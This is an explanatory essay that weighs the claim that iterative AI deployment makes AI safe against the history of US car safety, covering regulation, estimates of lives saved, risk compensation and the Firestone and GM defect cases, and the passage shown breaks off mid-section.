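# Does releasing a technology and fixing it later make it safe? Car-safety history and iterative AI deployment

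## The claim that releasing AI and fixing it makes it safe

In iterative deployment, developers release increasingly capable AI systems in steps and use what they learn from each step to make the next one safer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best-known advocate of this practice. It is an example of a much older pattern, deploy-then-fix, in which makers put a product into general use and correct its dangers as they appear. American carmakers followed that pattern for most of the twentieth century, and both supporters and critics of early AI release cite the history of cars as evidence.

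### OpenAI's argument

The fullest statement of the case is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. It begins with how OpenAI changed its mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does any cognitive task at least as well as a person. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little about AGI from earlier systems, and could at most rehearse by treating those weak systems as though they were already dangerous. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, each system resembles the next closely enough that its failures are worth studying, and a developer that doesn't release it misses the chance to learn from them.

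The argument also assumes that some failures show up only in real use. OpenAI believes that neither theory nor laboratory experiments are enough to predict every way an AI system will go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) later gave a supporting example from inside the company, which paused an internal model after failures that its tests had missed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further at a conference on November 18, 2026. He said that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026).

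OpenAI claims that releasing AI in steps lets developers learn about risks and misuse they would not otherwise have seen, gives society time to adjust while the systems are still fairly modest, and brings people the technology's benefits sooner. Car history can best test the claim about learning, because only that claim implies that repeated correction makes a product safe. Early benefits are not a safety argument, though they count when someone weighs the harm of releasing against the harm of waiting.

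The post also sets limits. OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may be unacceptable despite its benefits. In that case, it would probably test the model in secure settings, and might release it only in constrained environments or to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself. These limits had some practical relevance by September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that such a model needs stronger safeguards. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman voiced support for "pacing" AI development the same month.

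OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of that month, was a bigger departure. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. By calling for documentation before training continues, OpenAI has stopped relying on release alone to learn what is dangerous.

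### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's own history is the first test of this reasoning, though the people involved disagree about what happened. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs, but withheld the full model, citing the danger of misuse. A few news outlets got access to a demonstration. OpenAI later released a partial version, and the whole model months after that. The 2025 post attributes this caution to the older view that AGI would arrive in a jump.

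Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the release, rejects that account. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports Brundage's reply that OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which is iterative deployment as the company now describes it. Brundage said none of the caution was based on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. The order of the releases supports Brundage's account, whatever individual staff believed about AGI at the time.

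If the caution over GPT-2 in 2019 was a mistake, then anyone who wants to delay a release has to bring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will, in Brundage's words, "just keep shipping". Brundage called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Fears about GPT-2 may well have been overblown, as many researchers said at the time, but a precaution against an uncertain danger isn't foolish just because the danger failed to appear. GPT-2 was also a weak model, so its case is little help in deciding who should bear the burden of proof for a strong one.

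Other critics questioned the assumption that each new model resembles the last. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a good deal from earlier ones. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing in its post that insights from earlier models are useful "but not definitive" for later ones. Astra also illustrates how a model's usefulness can grow gradually while its danger increases suddenly at a threshold. A model that is somewhat better at finding software flaws than its predecessor may be the first that can break into well-protected systems unaided, and experience with the predecessor will not include such break-ins.

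### Why people compare AI with cars

Cars are a natural test of releasing a technology and fixing it later because they were in mass use long before there were safety rules for the vehicle. By the end of the 1920s Americans had registered 23 million vehicles, according to the AI company Imbue, and road deaths had more than tripled between 1915 and 1925. Seat belts and padded dashboards entered federal standards only in the 1960s. The record for cars is also long enough to show what the corrections were, how long they took and roughly what they achieved. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, note that US road deaths per capita peaked in 1937 and total deaths in 1972. Mass use of AI chatbots, by contrast, began with ChatGPT in late 2022.

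Those who favor early release cite this history to argue that people learn how to make a technology safe by using it. The patient advocate who writes as e-Patient Dave (2024) told an audience worried about medical AI that banning cars until turn signals, stoplights and anti-lock brakes existed would have achieved nothing, since people discovered the need for such things by driving. A commentary in RealClearMarkets (2023) argued that trial and error makes technology safer, and that a government that could not have imagined the seat belt will not make AI safe either. In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute recalls early laws that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each motor car, which held it to walking pace and so cancelled its main advantage over the horse. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach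 us about AI* accepts that some safety rules reduced deaths, but argues that they can do only so much while fallible people do the driving.

On the other side, Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a 2026 blog essay, credits regulation for the improvement in car safety. Carmakers said that buyers would choose safety if they wanted it, but buyers mostly looked at price and styling, and deaths fell after the rules changed. The essay argues that technology companies now repeat the carmakers' arguments. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts that learning from mistakes worked for cars, but in a piece carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), he called it an awful strategy for more powerful technologies such as nuclear weapons, where one mistake could do irreparable harm.

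Bill Gates, the cofounder of Microsoft, has argued on both sides. In a July 2023 blog post reported by Fortune (2023), Gates wrote that "we didn't ban cars" and listed what people did instead: speed limits, safety standards, licenses, and drunk-driving laws. In a longer extract published by OODA Loop, Gates compared AI at the time to cars before seat belts. By August 2026 Gates was more worried. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) reported on a new essay in which Gates asked for time to prepare. In an abridged text of the essay, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates called analogies to past innovations misleading, because nobody has experience with a technology that people can adopt so quickly or that can think like a human. The remark was mostly about jobs, but speed matters just as much when releasing a technology and fixing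 it later, because that depends on noticing harm and responding in time. TechSpot reported that Gates now wants mandatory review before companies release systems that could help someone make a pathogen.

The research group AI Impacts objects in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that an AI system's behavior in development and testing is not a reliable guide to its behavior after deployment. OpenAI starts from nearly the same observation but concludes that developers have to deploy a system to learn how it will behave. The two disagree about how much harm could result from learning this way.

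### The correction loop

RealClearMarkets credits trial and error with the seat belt and Third Bit credits regulation. Both can be partly right, because inventing a belt and getting it into every car are separate achievements. "Releasing and fixing" covers a whole sequence of such achievements, the correction loop:

1. A product in use causes harm, or comes close to it.
2. Somebody detects the harm and sees that it belongs to a pattern. One crash looks like bad luck or bad driving. To see more in it, people need many reports and some measure of exposure, that is, of how much the product is in use.
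3. Investigators find the cause, which may lie in the product, in the user or in the surroundings.
4. Engineers devise a remedy.
5. The remedy comes into general use, through the market, by law or by repair of products already sold.
6. Somebody checks that the harm really fell, and that the remedy did not bring a new danger with it.

A failure at any stage stops the loop, and people keep getting hurt until the loop is complete. The stages can move at very different speeds, as they did with seat belts. An engineer at Volvo developed the modern three-point belt in the late 1950s, and the company let every other maker use the patent. The United States didn't require belts in new cars until 1968, and states didn't start making drivers wear them until the 1980s, as Third Bit recounts. OpenAI's post contains a lot about detecting failures and devising remedies, which a developer can do by itself.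 It contains less about who makes other developers adopt a remedy, or who checks from outside that it worked.

### Three meanings of "converge"

The claim that repeated fixing converges on safety can mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Let *r* be the risk per unit of use, such as deaths per mile driven or serious failures per million tasks, and let *E* be the exposure, or total use, in a given year. The harm in that year is *r* × *E*.

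The weakest claim is that *r* falls, but the number of victims can still grow. For example, if the risk per mile halves while people drive three times as far, deaths rise by half.

A stronger claim is that *r* falls to an acceptable level and stays there. *r* can decline for decades and then level off while it is still too high, and what counts as too high depends on the benefits and on who is judging. OpenAI's thesis is worth testing in this stronger sense, where converging on safety means reaching a low and stable risk per use.

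Whether the harm along the way was acceptable is a separate question, which depends on the sum of *r* × *E* over all the years, including the early ones when *r* was high. A product can end up very safe and still have killed far more people than necessary. A single large enough accident would also make the total harm unacceptable, whatever happened to *r* afterwards.

*Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an October 2026 interview in which Altman said that the world should accept some hacks, scams and misuse because people will do far more good than bad with AI. He said it should accept "bounded risks" but no catastrophic ones. This position is in tension with the premise about foresight, because a company that cannot predict how its models will fail is poorly placed to promise that the failures will stay within bounds. The natural reply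 is that each step is small, so the worst new failure should not be much worse than the last, but then the whole argument again depends on continuity.

### US car regulation in brief

The US federal government set no general safety rules for car design for about the first two thirds of the twentieth century. States and cities regulated drivers and roads, beginning with a speed limit in 1901, but left car design to manufacturers.

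In 1966, after General Motors had to apologize for spying on its critic Ralph Nader, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The Act led to what is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets car-safety standards and oversees recalls. The standards specify how all new vehicles must perform, and they apply before anyone has shown a particular vehicle to be defective. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst say the early agency's main job was writing these standards. Some were technology-forcing, meaning they required safety equipment that carmakers had no plans to develop.

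The first standards for new cars took effect in 1968. They shifted part of the burden of proof to carmakers, who could no longer sell a new model that didn't meet the standards.

A recall, by contrast, begins when a safety defect is found in vehicles already on the road, and the maker must notify the owners and remedy the defect. The 1966 Act required only the notice, but since 1974 the law has also required carmakers to provide the remedy for free. Recalls are much closer to deploy-then-fix than NHTSA's other instrument, safety standards, and the agency came to rely on them. Mashaw and Harfst date the agency's rule-writing phase to the years up to 1974. Courts and politicians were skeptical of its standards but liked its recalls, and by the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing rules. When it resumed around 2000, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planning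 to install.

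## How much safer cars became, and what made them so

American roads are more than twenty times safer per mile driven than they were a century ago. Federal statistics put the death rate at about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, 15 in 1930, 11 in 1940, 7 in 1950 and 5 in 1960. By 2025 it was 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

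Much of this improvement came before the federal government had any rules on car design. Between 1921 and 1966, the year Congress passed the Safety Act, the rate fell by about 77 percent, or 3.2 percent a year. Between 1966 and 2025 it fell by 80 percent, or 2.7 percent a year. The early decline is the best evidence in car history for relying on trial and error. Better roads, traffic signals, driver licensing, four-wheel brakes and safety glass all spread in those decades, but the country kept no national record of fatal crashes until 1975, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The decline also stopped before the Safety Act, with the rate rising from about 5.1 in 1960 to about 5.5 in 1966.

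Recent progress has stalled too. The lowest rate for any full year is still 1.08, in 2014. The rate climbed to 1.38 in 2021 and has only now fallen most of the way back. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but first quarters always run low, and the first quarter of 2014 had the same rate. Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports 1.02 for the first half of the year. It attributes the rise during the pandemic to drivers, some of whom thought the police were less likely to ticket them on emptier roads, while others drove drunk or drugged more often.

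The risk per mile has become far lower than it once was, but it rose by 28 percent in one seven-year period while newer, better-equipped cars were replacing old ones.

### Separating the car from everything else

A falling death rate doesn't show what lowered it. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a report for NHTSA, lists several causes outside the car: safer roads, campaigns and laws against drunk driving, faster ambulances and better surgery. Young people, who crash more, also became a smaller share of drivers, and women, who crash less, came to drive a larger share of the miles.

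To isolate the car's contribution, Kahane used NHTSA's checks of whether its remedies worked, the last stage of the correction loop. Since 1975 the agency has published 82 evaluations of individual safety features, based on real crashes. A typical one compares vehicles built just before a model got a feature with vehicles built just after.

Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal crashes between vehicles. Their cars have 1960 technology, so the steering column is rigid and there is no airbag.

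1. An energy-absorbing steering column, which gives way when the driver's chest hits it, reduces deaths in frontal crashes by 12.1 percent. With this column, 879 of the drivers would have died.
2. A three-point belt reduces the remaining risk by 42 percent, which leaves 510 deaths.
3. A frontal airbag reduces what is left by 25.3 percent, which leaves 381.

Each percentage applies only to the deaths that the earlier features did not prevent, so the effects multiply: 1,000 × 0.879 × 0.58 × 0.747 ≈ 381.

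In practice, Kahane runs the calculation backwards, because the crash records contain only the people who died. If 381 belted drivers died in cars with airbags, then 510 would have died without the airbags, 879 if the belts were also removed, and 1,000 if the cars also had rigid steering columns. The 381 recorded deaths imply that another 619 drivers survived because of the equipment. Nobody can identify the individual survivors, and in a shorter paper with the same title Kahane calls the inference "a leap of faith". Removing the features in a different order would change the number of lives credited to each one, but not the total.

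Kahane repeated this for every recorded death and every feature NHTSA had found to save lives, and estimated that safety equipment saved 613,501 people from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts saved 329,715 of them, more than half. Energy-absorbing steering columns saved the next most, 79,989. Frontal airbags saved far fewer, 42,856, mostly because they had been in use for a much shorter time. The table gives Kahane's figures for people in cars, pickups, SUVs and vans.

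| Year | Actual deaths | Deaths without the safety equipment | Share averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 28,183 | 28,298 | 0.40% |
| 1966 | 39,130 | 39,465 | 0.85% |
| 1978 | 34,988 | 38,951 | 10.18% |
| 1988 | 34,245 | 45,461 | 24.67% |
| 2000 | 32,241 | 54,465 | 40.81% |
| 2012 | 21,696 | 49,214 | 55.92% |

Subtracting the share averted from 100 gives an index of the risk that comes from the vehicle itself. The index fell from 100 in 1955 to 44 in 2012, so the same driver covering the same miles on the same roads was 56 percent less likely to die in the average vehicle of 2012 than in that of 1955. The average decline was about 1.4 percent a year, but progress was very uneven. The index had dropped only to 87 by 1983, then nearly halved over the next 29 years. Its only abrupt fall was from 1984 to 1988, when state laws made millions of people wear the seat belts their cars already had.

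The death rate per mile for people in vehicles fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012, but the number of deaths fell by less than a quarter because Americans were driving four times as many miles. Without the safety equipment, the number of deaths would have risen by almost three quarters.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* extends the count to 2019 and estimates that the standards had prevented more than 860,000 deaths since 1968. They prevented about 40,000 deaths in 2019, more than the 36,355 that occurred on US roads that year.

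### What the delay cost

Kahane's table also makes it possible to estimate how many people died because the remedies came late. From 1960 to 1967, 271,867 people in vehicles would have died if there had been no safety equipment, and the little equipment in use saved 1,810 of them. If safety equipment had prevented 10.18 percent of these deaths, the share it prevented in 1978, it would have saved about 27,700 people, roughly 25,900 more than it did.

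This assumes that the equipment and belt use of 1978 were attainable in 1960, which is only partly true. Carmakers had offered factory-installed lap belts since 1956. But energy-absorbing steering columns first reached the market in 1967 and steel beams in side doors in 1969, and the country could not have replaced all its cars at once anyway. On the other hand, 1978 is a modest standard, because most Americans still did not wear seat belts.

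A different calculation avoids the assumption. Suppose the whole history had run one year ahead, so that each year from 1960 to 2011 had the share of averted deaths that the following year actually had. Summing the difference over Kahane's table gives about 25,000 people who would have lived over that half century without a single year's delay. By the end of the period the average vehicle was much safer, but the later improvements did not help the 1.7 million people who had died in vehicles since 1960.

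### Would the fall have come anyway?

Mashaw and Harfst doubt that safety rules deserve much of the credit. They find Kahane's baseline implausible because it assumes that, without government action, car technology would have stood still for forty years and nobody would ever have buckled up. Kahane accepts that the baseline is hypothetical. If deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have stayed off the road on weekend nights.

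Mashaw and Harfst also use NHTSA's figures to argue that about 73 percent of the fall in the death rate since 1966 would have happened without any of the safety equipment. Their arithmetic is sound. The death rate for people in vehicles fell from 4.57 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 0.82 in 2012, a drop of 3.75. Going by Kahane's table, the 2012 rate would have been about 1.86 without the equipment, so better roads, drivers and medicine would have produced most of the drop on their own.

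The same reasoning also works in reverse. If the drivers of 1966 had driven the vehicles of 2012 on the roads of 1966, the rate would have been about 2.03, and the equipment alone would have achieved 68 percent of the drop. The two shares add up to well over 100 percent because the two causes multiply, and whichever comes first in the calculation gets the larger share. Kahane's method avoids this problem and gives each cause about half the credit. From 1960 to 2012, the index for the vehicle fell from 100 to 44 and the index for everything else fell from 100 to 43, and 0.44 × 0.43 gives the 0.19 that remained of the original death rate.

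The two halves of the improvement came at different times. The index for everything other than the vehicle fell to 51 by 1983, with most of the drop between 1965 and 1975, when the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years, many interstate highways opened, and an energy crisis led to a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The vehicle index was still above 90 in 1975. Deaths did fall after the rules of the late 1960s, as critics of the car industry say, but the rules explain little of the first decade's decline. After 1983, nearly all of the net improvement came from the vehicle and from people wearing its belts. Kahane cautions that drunk driving also declined in those years, and that an aging population and the move to outer suburbs probably hid the benefit.

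It is still unclear whether regulators or carmakers deserve the credit for the equipment. NHTSA linked 18 life-saving features to its standards for cars, and Mashaw and Harfst point out that carmakers introduced all of them before the relevant standard took effect. In 14 cases, at least half of new cars had the feature by then. However, nine of those 14 belonged to the first set of standards, which Congress had told the agency to base on existing standards. A carmaker that installs a feature shortly before a deadline may also be responding to the deadline. For example, energy-absorbing steering columns first appeared on 1967 models, and the standard for them took effect on January 1, 1968.

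NHTSA's *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 percent of the benefits from 1968 to 2019 to the federal standards and 37 percent to equipment that makers installed voluntarily. (NHTSA's announcement credits the standards with all 860,000 lives saved.) The study values the total benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion, so the standards' benefits would have exceeded their costs even if they deserved far less than 63 percent of the credit.

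Any such split depends on a guess about what carmakers would have done without a rule. Mashaw and Harfst objected to NHTSA's earlier accounting because it in effect assumed that a feature would have stopped spreading when the agency stepped in, but they admit that they have no independent data on what carmakers would have done. They also cite insurance researchers who estimated that federal mandates could speed up the spread of some crash-avoidance features by as much as six years, and in one case by fifteen. So a rule can matter a great deal even if the feature would have spread without it, because having the feature a few years earlier can save tens of thousands of lives.

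### Do safer cars make drivers take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman made a more radical objection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers accept some danger in exchange for speed and convenience, so they drive less carefully when a car protects them better. Engineering studies at the time implied that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the required equipment. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the death rates of 1947 to 1965, before the federal standards, and used it to predict what the rates would have been without regulation up to 1972. The actual rates were about the same. He concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out almost the whole benefit, and found signs that it had shifted some of the deaths from people in cars to pedestrians.

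Kahane's later figures suggest a simpler explanation for the missing benefit. Kahane estimates that safety equipment prevented only about 5 percent of potential deaths among people in vehicles in 1972, when most cars on the road still lacked much of the new equipment and few people wore belts. An effect that small would be hard to see in national death rates even if nobody drove any differently.

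Kahane's method cannot by itself rule out riskier driving, because many of the evaluations behind it measure how well people survive crashes, not how often they crash. But any extra crashes would raise the index for everything other than the vehicle. If drivers had fully offset the safety gains between 1983 and 2012, that index would have had to double, from 51 to about 101, but it fell to 43. Pedestrian deaths, which Peltzman's theory predicts should rise, fell by about half between the late 1970s and 2009 as belts and airbags spread. This is strong evidence against a complete offset, though better roads and less drunk driving could be hiding a partial one.

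Studies of particular features give mixed results. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared states as they adopted belt laws. They found that belt use reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed, and found no significant sign of more dangerous driving. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) studied drivers in Washington State who had acquired airbags and antilock brakes, and concluded that these drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. This trade is most plausible with antilock brakes, because a driver can feel them working and rely on them. Mashaw and Harfst report that NHTSA said in 2002 it had no statistically reliable basis for concluding that antilock brakes reduce deaths in cars and light trucks. A safety feature that works in a test can evidently fail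 on the road because people adapt to it, and only a check on actual use will reveal that.

### Who gained least

Other rich countries improved much faster than the United States. A 2016 comparison by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that crash deaths per person fell by 31 percent in the United States between 2000 and 2013, and by an average of 56 percent in 19 other rich countries. The United States ended with the highest rate of the 20. Part of the gap comes from how much Americans drive, and the US death rate per mile was only the fifth highest. But the amount of driving doesn't explain why the other countries improved faster. Among the countries with data, the United States was near the bottom for front-seat belt use and had the second-highest share of deaths involving alcohol. Other countries applied the well-known remedies for both problems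 more thoroughly. During the pandemic, the US death rate rose much more than the rates in other developed countries, according to Claims Journal.

Within the United States, people outside the vehicle gained least from safer vehicles. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists accounted for only 2,936 of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's total, or less than half of one percent. Almost every feature Kahane counted protects the people inside the vehicle, and only better brakes and stability control also helped people outside it.

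More recently, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists have risen. Pedestrian deaths rose by more than 50 percent in the decade to 2019, to over 6,500 a year, the most in thirty years, according to Saylor's 2022 law review comment, *The Road to Transportation Justice*. Cyclist deaths reached their highest level in more than four decades in 2023 and rose again in 2025, by 4 percent to 1,148.

Saylor blames the shift from ordinary cars to SUVs and pickups, whose weight and tall, blunt fronts make collisions more dangerous for people outside the vehicle. As of 2016, SUVs were 28 percent more likely than cars to kill someone in a car they hit, and pickups were 158 percent more likely. The timing doesn't perfectly fit the rise in pedestrian deaths, which began about a decade after 1999, when SUVs and pickups together were already outselling cars. Some of the lag may be due to the years it takes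 for large vehicles to make up a large share of the vehicles on the road. Saylor also notes that crashes have become deadlier for pedestrians, which would be expected if vehicle design were part of the cause.

NHTSA's researchers had known about these dangers since the mid-1970s, Saylor found, but the agency repeatedly postponed or abandoned rules to address them. In 2003 a Senate committee heard that SUVs and pickups posed two main dangers, each killing about 2,000 people a year: they rolled over, mostly killing their own occupants, and they crushed smaller cars. Congress ordered a rule against rollovers within two years, and NHTSA soon required stability control on all new vehicles. For collisions with smaller cars, the agency settled for voluntary standards written by the carmakers. A later NHTSA evaluation found that these standards reduced deaths in the other car by 8 percent on average,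 but that in collisions with pickups those deaths rose by 5 percent.

Saylor attributes this to regulators seeing their job as protecting the people who buy cars. Buyers have much more reason to pay for a vehicle that won't roll over on their family than to give up a large SUV because it might kill a stranger, so the market will not correct the danger to strangers, however well researchers understand it.

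## How crash data reveals danger

Fixing a technology after release depends on somebody noticing the harm, and for American cars this happens in two ways. Analysts count deaths and measure how effectively known safety features prevent them. This has worked well, though slowly, for half a century. Other staff search for defects that nobody has identified yet. They failed badly with Firestone tires in the 1990s and General Motors ignition switches in the 2000s. Each defect probably killed more than a hundred people, and in both cases somebody outside the company and the regulator had noticed the pattern years before the recall.

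### From a crash to a statistic

The record of a fatal crash begins with a police report. An NHTSA-trained state employee gathers that report, the death certificate, coroner's and ambulance records, and driver's license and vehicle registration files, and codes them into the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS). Since 1975, FARS has covered every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days, according to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System* (2014). By 2013, each crash had 143 coded items, and the software rejected contradictory entries, such as a crash listed as happening at 11 a.m. and at dusk.

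The 30-day rule leaves out people who die of their injuries later, but it is the same in every state, so it hardly affects comparisons. Delay is a bigger drawback, because NHTSA estimates the national death toll within months but takes much longer to release the details of each crash. NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual* (2025) covers crashes only up to 2023.

Most crashes kill nobody, and there are too many of them to study individually, so NHTSA takes samples. It began collecting detailed crash data at ten sites in 1979. In 1988 it divided the work between a sample of police reports and a set of crashes that investigators examined in more depth. By 2005 the in-depth program had 27 sites, and analysts weighted its cases to represent every police-reported crash in the country that left a car, van or light truck needing a tow.

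The counts of harm come from these sources. For exposure, NHTSA uses the Federal Highway Administration's estimates of how many miles Americans drive, which are based largely on the states' traffic counts.

Before 1975 the United States knew roughly how many people died on its roads, but no national file linked each death to the vehicle involved. The most detailed knowledge came from Cornell University's medical school, where Hugh DeHaven founded the Crash Injury Research project in 1942 and ran it until 1954. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*, his early research found a clear relationship between an airplane's design and its occupants' chances of surviving a crash. A sister project for cars followed in 1953. By 1958 police, doctors and health officials in sixteen states were sending it data, which it used in one study of injuries from side windows in 715 accidents.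 The Army, the Public Health Service, Ford and Chrysler helped pay for the work.

Research like this could identify the parts of a car that hurt people. But it covered only the states that took part, so it could not show whether a fix had lowered the national death rate.

### Measuring what a safety feature does

When NHTSA compares vehicles built just before and just after a model got a feature, the two groups are nearly identical and attract similar buyers. But nobody knows exactly how far each group drives, so analysts often use the number of crashes that the feature cannot affect in place of mileage.

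Take stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It should prevent crashes in which the driver loses control, but it does nothing for a car that another driver hits at a red light. Let *A* be the number of fatal loss-of-control crashes and *C* the number of fatal crashes that stability control cannot affect, with 0 for the older cars and 1 for the newer ones. The share of loss-of-control crashes that the feature prevents is then

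*E* = 1 − (*A*₁/*C*₁) / (*A*₀/*C*₀)

Suppose that the older cars had 100 loss-of-control crashes and 200 of the other kind, and the newer cars had 60 and 180. The ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so *E* is about 33 percent. But with so few crashes, chance could have produced much of the difference, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 54 percent. With a tenth as many crashes of each kind, the estimate would still be 33 percent, but the interval would run from an 80 percent reduction to a more than twofold increase, so analysts could not tell whether the risk had fallen or risen.

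Researchers have to wait for enough crash data because deaths are rare. At one death per 100 million miles, 200,000 cars that each cover 12,000 miles a year would be involved in about 24 deaths annually, and only some of those would be in crashes that the feature might prevent. Stability control was first used as standard equipment in 1998 (Canis 2021, *Motor Vehicle Safety*). Both it and curtain airbags were on sale by 2002, but neither had been used enough on the road to be included in NHTSA's 2004 study of lives saved. When Kahane updated the study a decade later, these and other late additions raised the estimate for the years up to 2002 by about 3,900 lives. The update still had to leave out tire-pressure monitors, which carmakers had phased in from 2006 to 2008.

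Insurers can often get an answer sooner because they see many more crashes. IIHS's *Who we are*, a page from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that its sister organization found collision losses 15 to 17 percent lower in vehicles with stability control. More carmakers then began fitting it. Repair bills are only a rough guide to deaths, but they can be useful when a precise answer takes ten years.

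All of these comparisons need a known change to the car and a known date. Somebody looking for an unknown defect usually has neither.

### Firestone: the evidence was in other people's files

NHTSA has long relied mainly on owners' complaints to find defects. These complaints were a poor way to detect the problem with certain Firestone tires, many of them on the Ford Explorer, a popular SUV. After several years of use, the tread and outer steel belt could peel off at high speed and cause the driver to lose control.

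In July 1998, a State Farm claims handler asked Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer, to look into Firestone tread failures. Boyden found about 20 cases going back to 1992 and e-mailed NHTSA, according to Auburn University. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that State Farm also telephoned the agency in mid-1999 about the growing number of claims.

NHTSA filed the e-mail and did nothing about it. At a U.S. House hearing in September 2000, the agency's new head, Sue Bailey, first testified that an employee had analyzed the e-mail and written a memo. She corrected this during the hearing. Staff had written the memo only the month before, and the employee did not remember receiving the e-mail.

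Bailey pointed out that 20 cases in six years was very few when the company had made more than 40 million tires. It was reasonable to compare failures with the number of tires made, but both numbers were misleading. State Farm insured only about one car in five, and the cases it knew about were a small part of the total. Firestone had 772 claims in 1999 alone, while NHTSA knew of 90 complaints when it opened an investigation. The tires rarely failed in their first three years, so many of the 40 million were still too new to be likely to fail.

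The law did not require Firestone to report its claims to NHTSA, or Ford to report that it had begun replacing tires on Explorers in Saudi Arabia and neighboring countries in September 1999. But Representative Fred Upton said that NHTSA's own database, FARS, contained 29 deaths in Explorers with the suspect tires by the end of 1998. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, testified that NHTSA's defect staff did not normally consult FARS until they had opened an investigation.

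Regulators opened an investigation on May 2, 2000, about 22 months after Boyden's e-mail and only after a Houston television station had reported on the tire failures. Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tires 14 weeks later. By then, fewer than half of them were still in use.

Accounting for how long tires had been in use later revealed more of the problem. Some newer Firestone tires seemed safer than the recalled ones only because they had spent less time on the road. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) compared tires of the same age and found that those from two other factories were failing in much the same way as the recalled tires and doing far worse than the Goodyear tires fitted to many other Explorers. By September 2001, complaints in NHTSA's database attributed 192 deaths to the recalled tires and these similar ones.

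### Early-warning reports

Congress responded in late 2000 with the TREAD Act, which let NHTSA demand regular data from manufacturers before anyone suspected a particular defect. Every quarter, manufacturers must report all claims and notices of deaths and injuries. They also send counts of warranty claims, owner complaints, property damage claims and dealer reports, and copies of more detailed technical reports from other sources. They must tell NHTSA when they recall a vehicle abroad that is similar to one they sell in the United States.

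These rules closed the main gaps in the Firestone case, but more data helps only if somebody examines it properly. The best account of what NHTSA did with the data is a 2015 report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts...*

Carmakers sorted their reports into 24 broad categories, although a typical vehicle has more than 15,000 components. A fault in an airbag part inside a seat could go under airbags, seats or electrical system. NHTSA then ran statistical tests on the counts without first working out what results to expect if there were no defect, so it could not tell whether a cluster of reports reflected a real problem or chance.

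The agency's staff preferred owner complaints, which arrived sooner. The agency received at least 40,000 a year from 2010 and nearly 78,000 in 2014. One employee read them all, about 330 each working day, and spent roughly half the day on other duties, which left only seconds to judge each complaint. The employee passed about 10 percent of them to eight specialists. The employee estimated that owners named the wrong part in half to three quarters of complaints.

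### The GM ignition switch: NHTSA had the evidence

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars, a knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stalled, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. To understand the danger, somebody had to connect the stalling with the airbag failures, which looked like unrelated problems.

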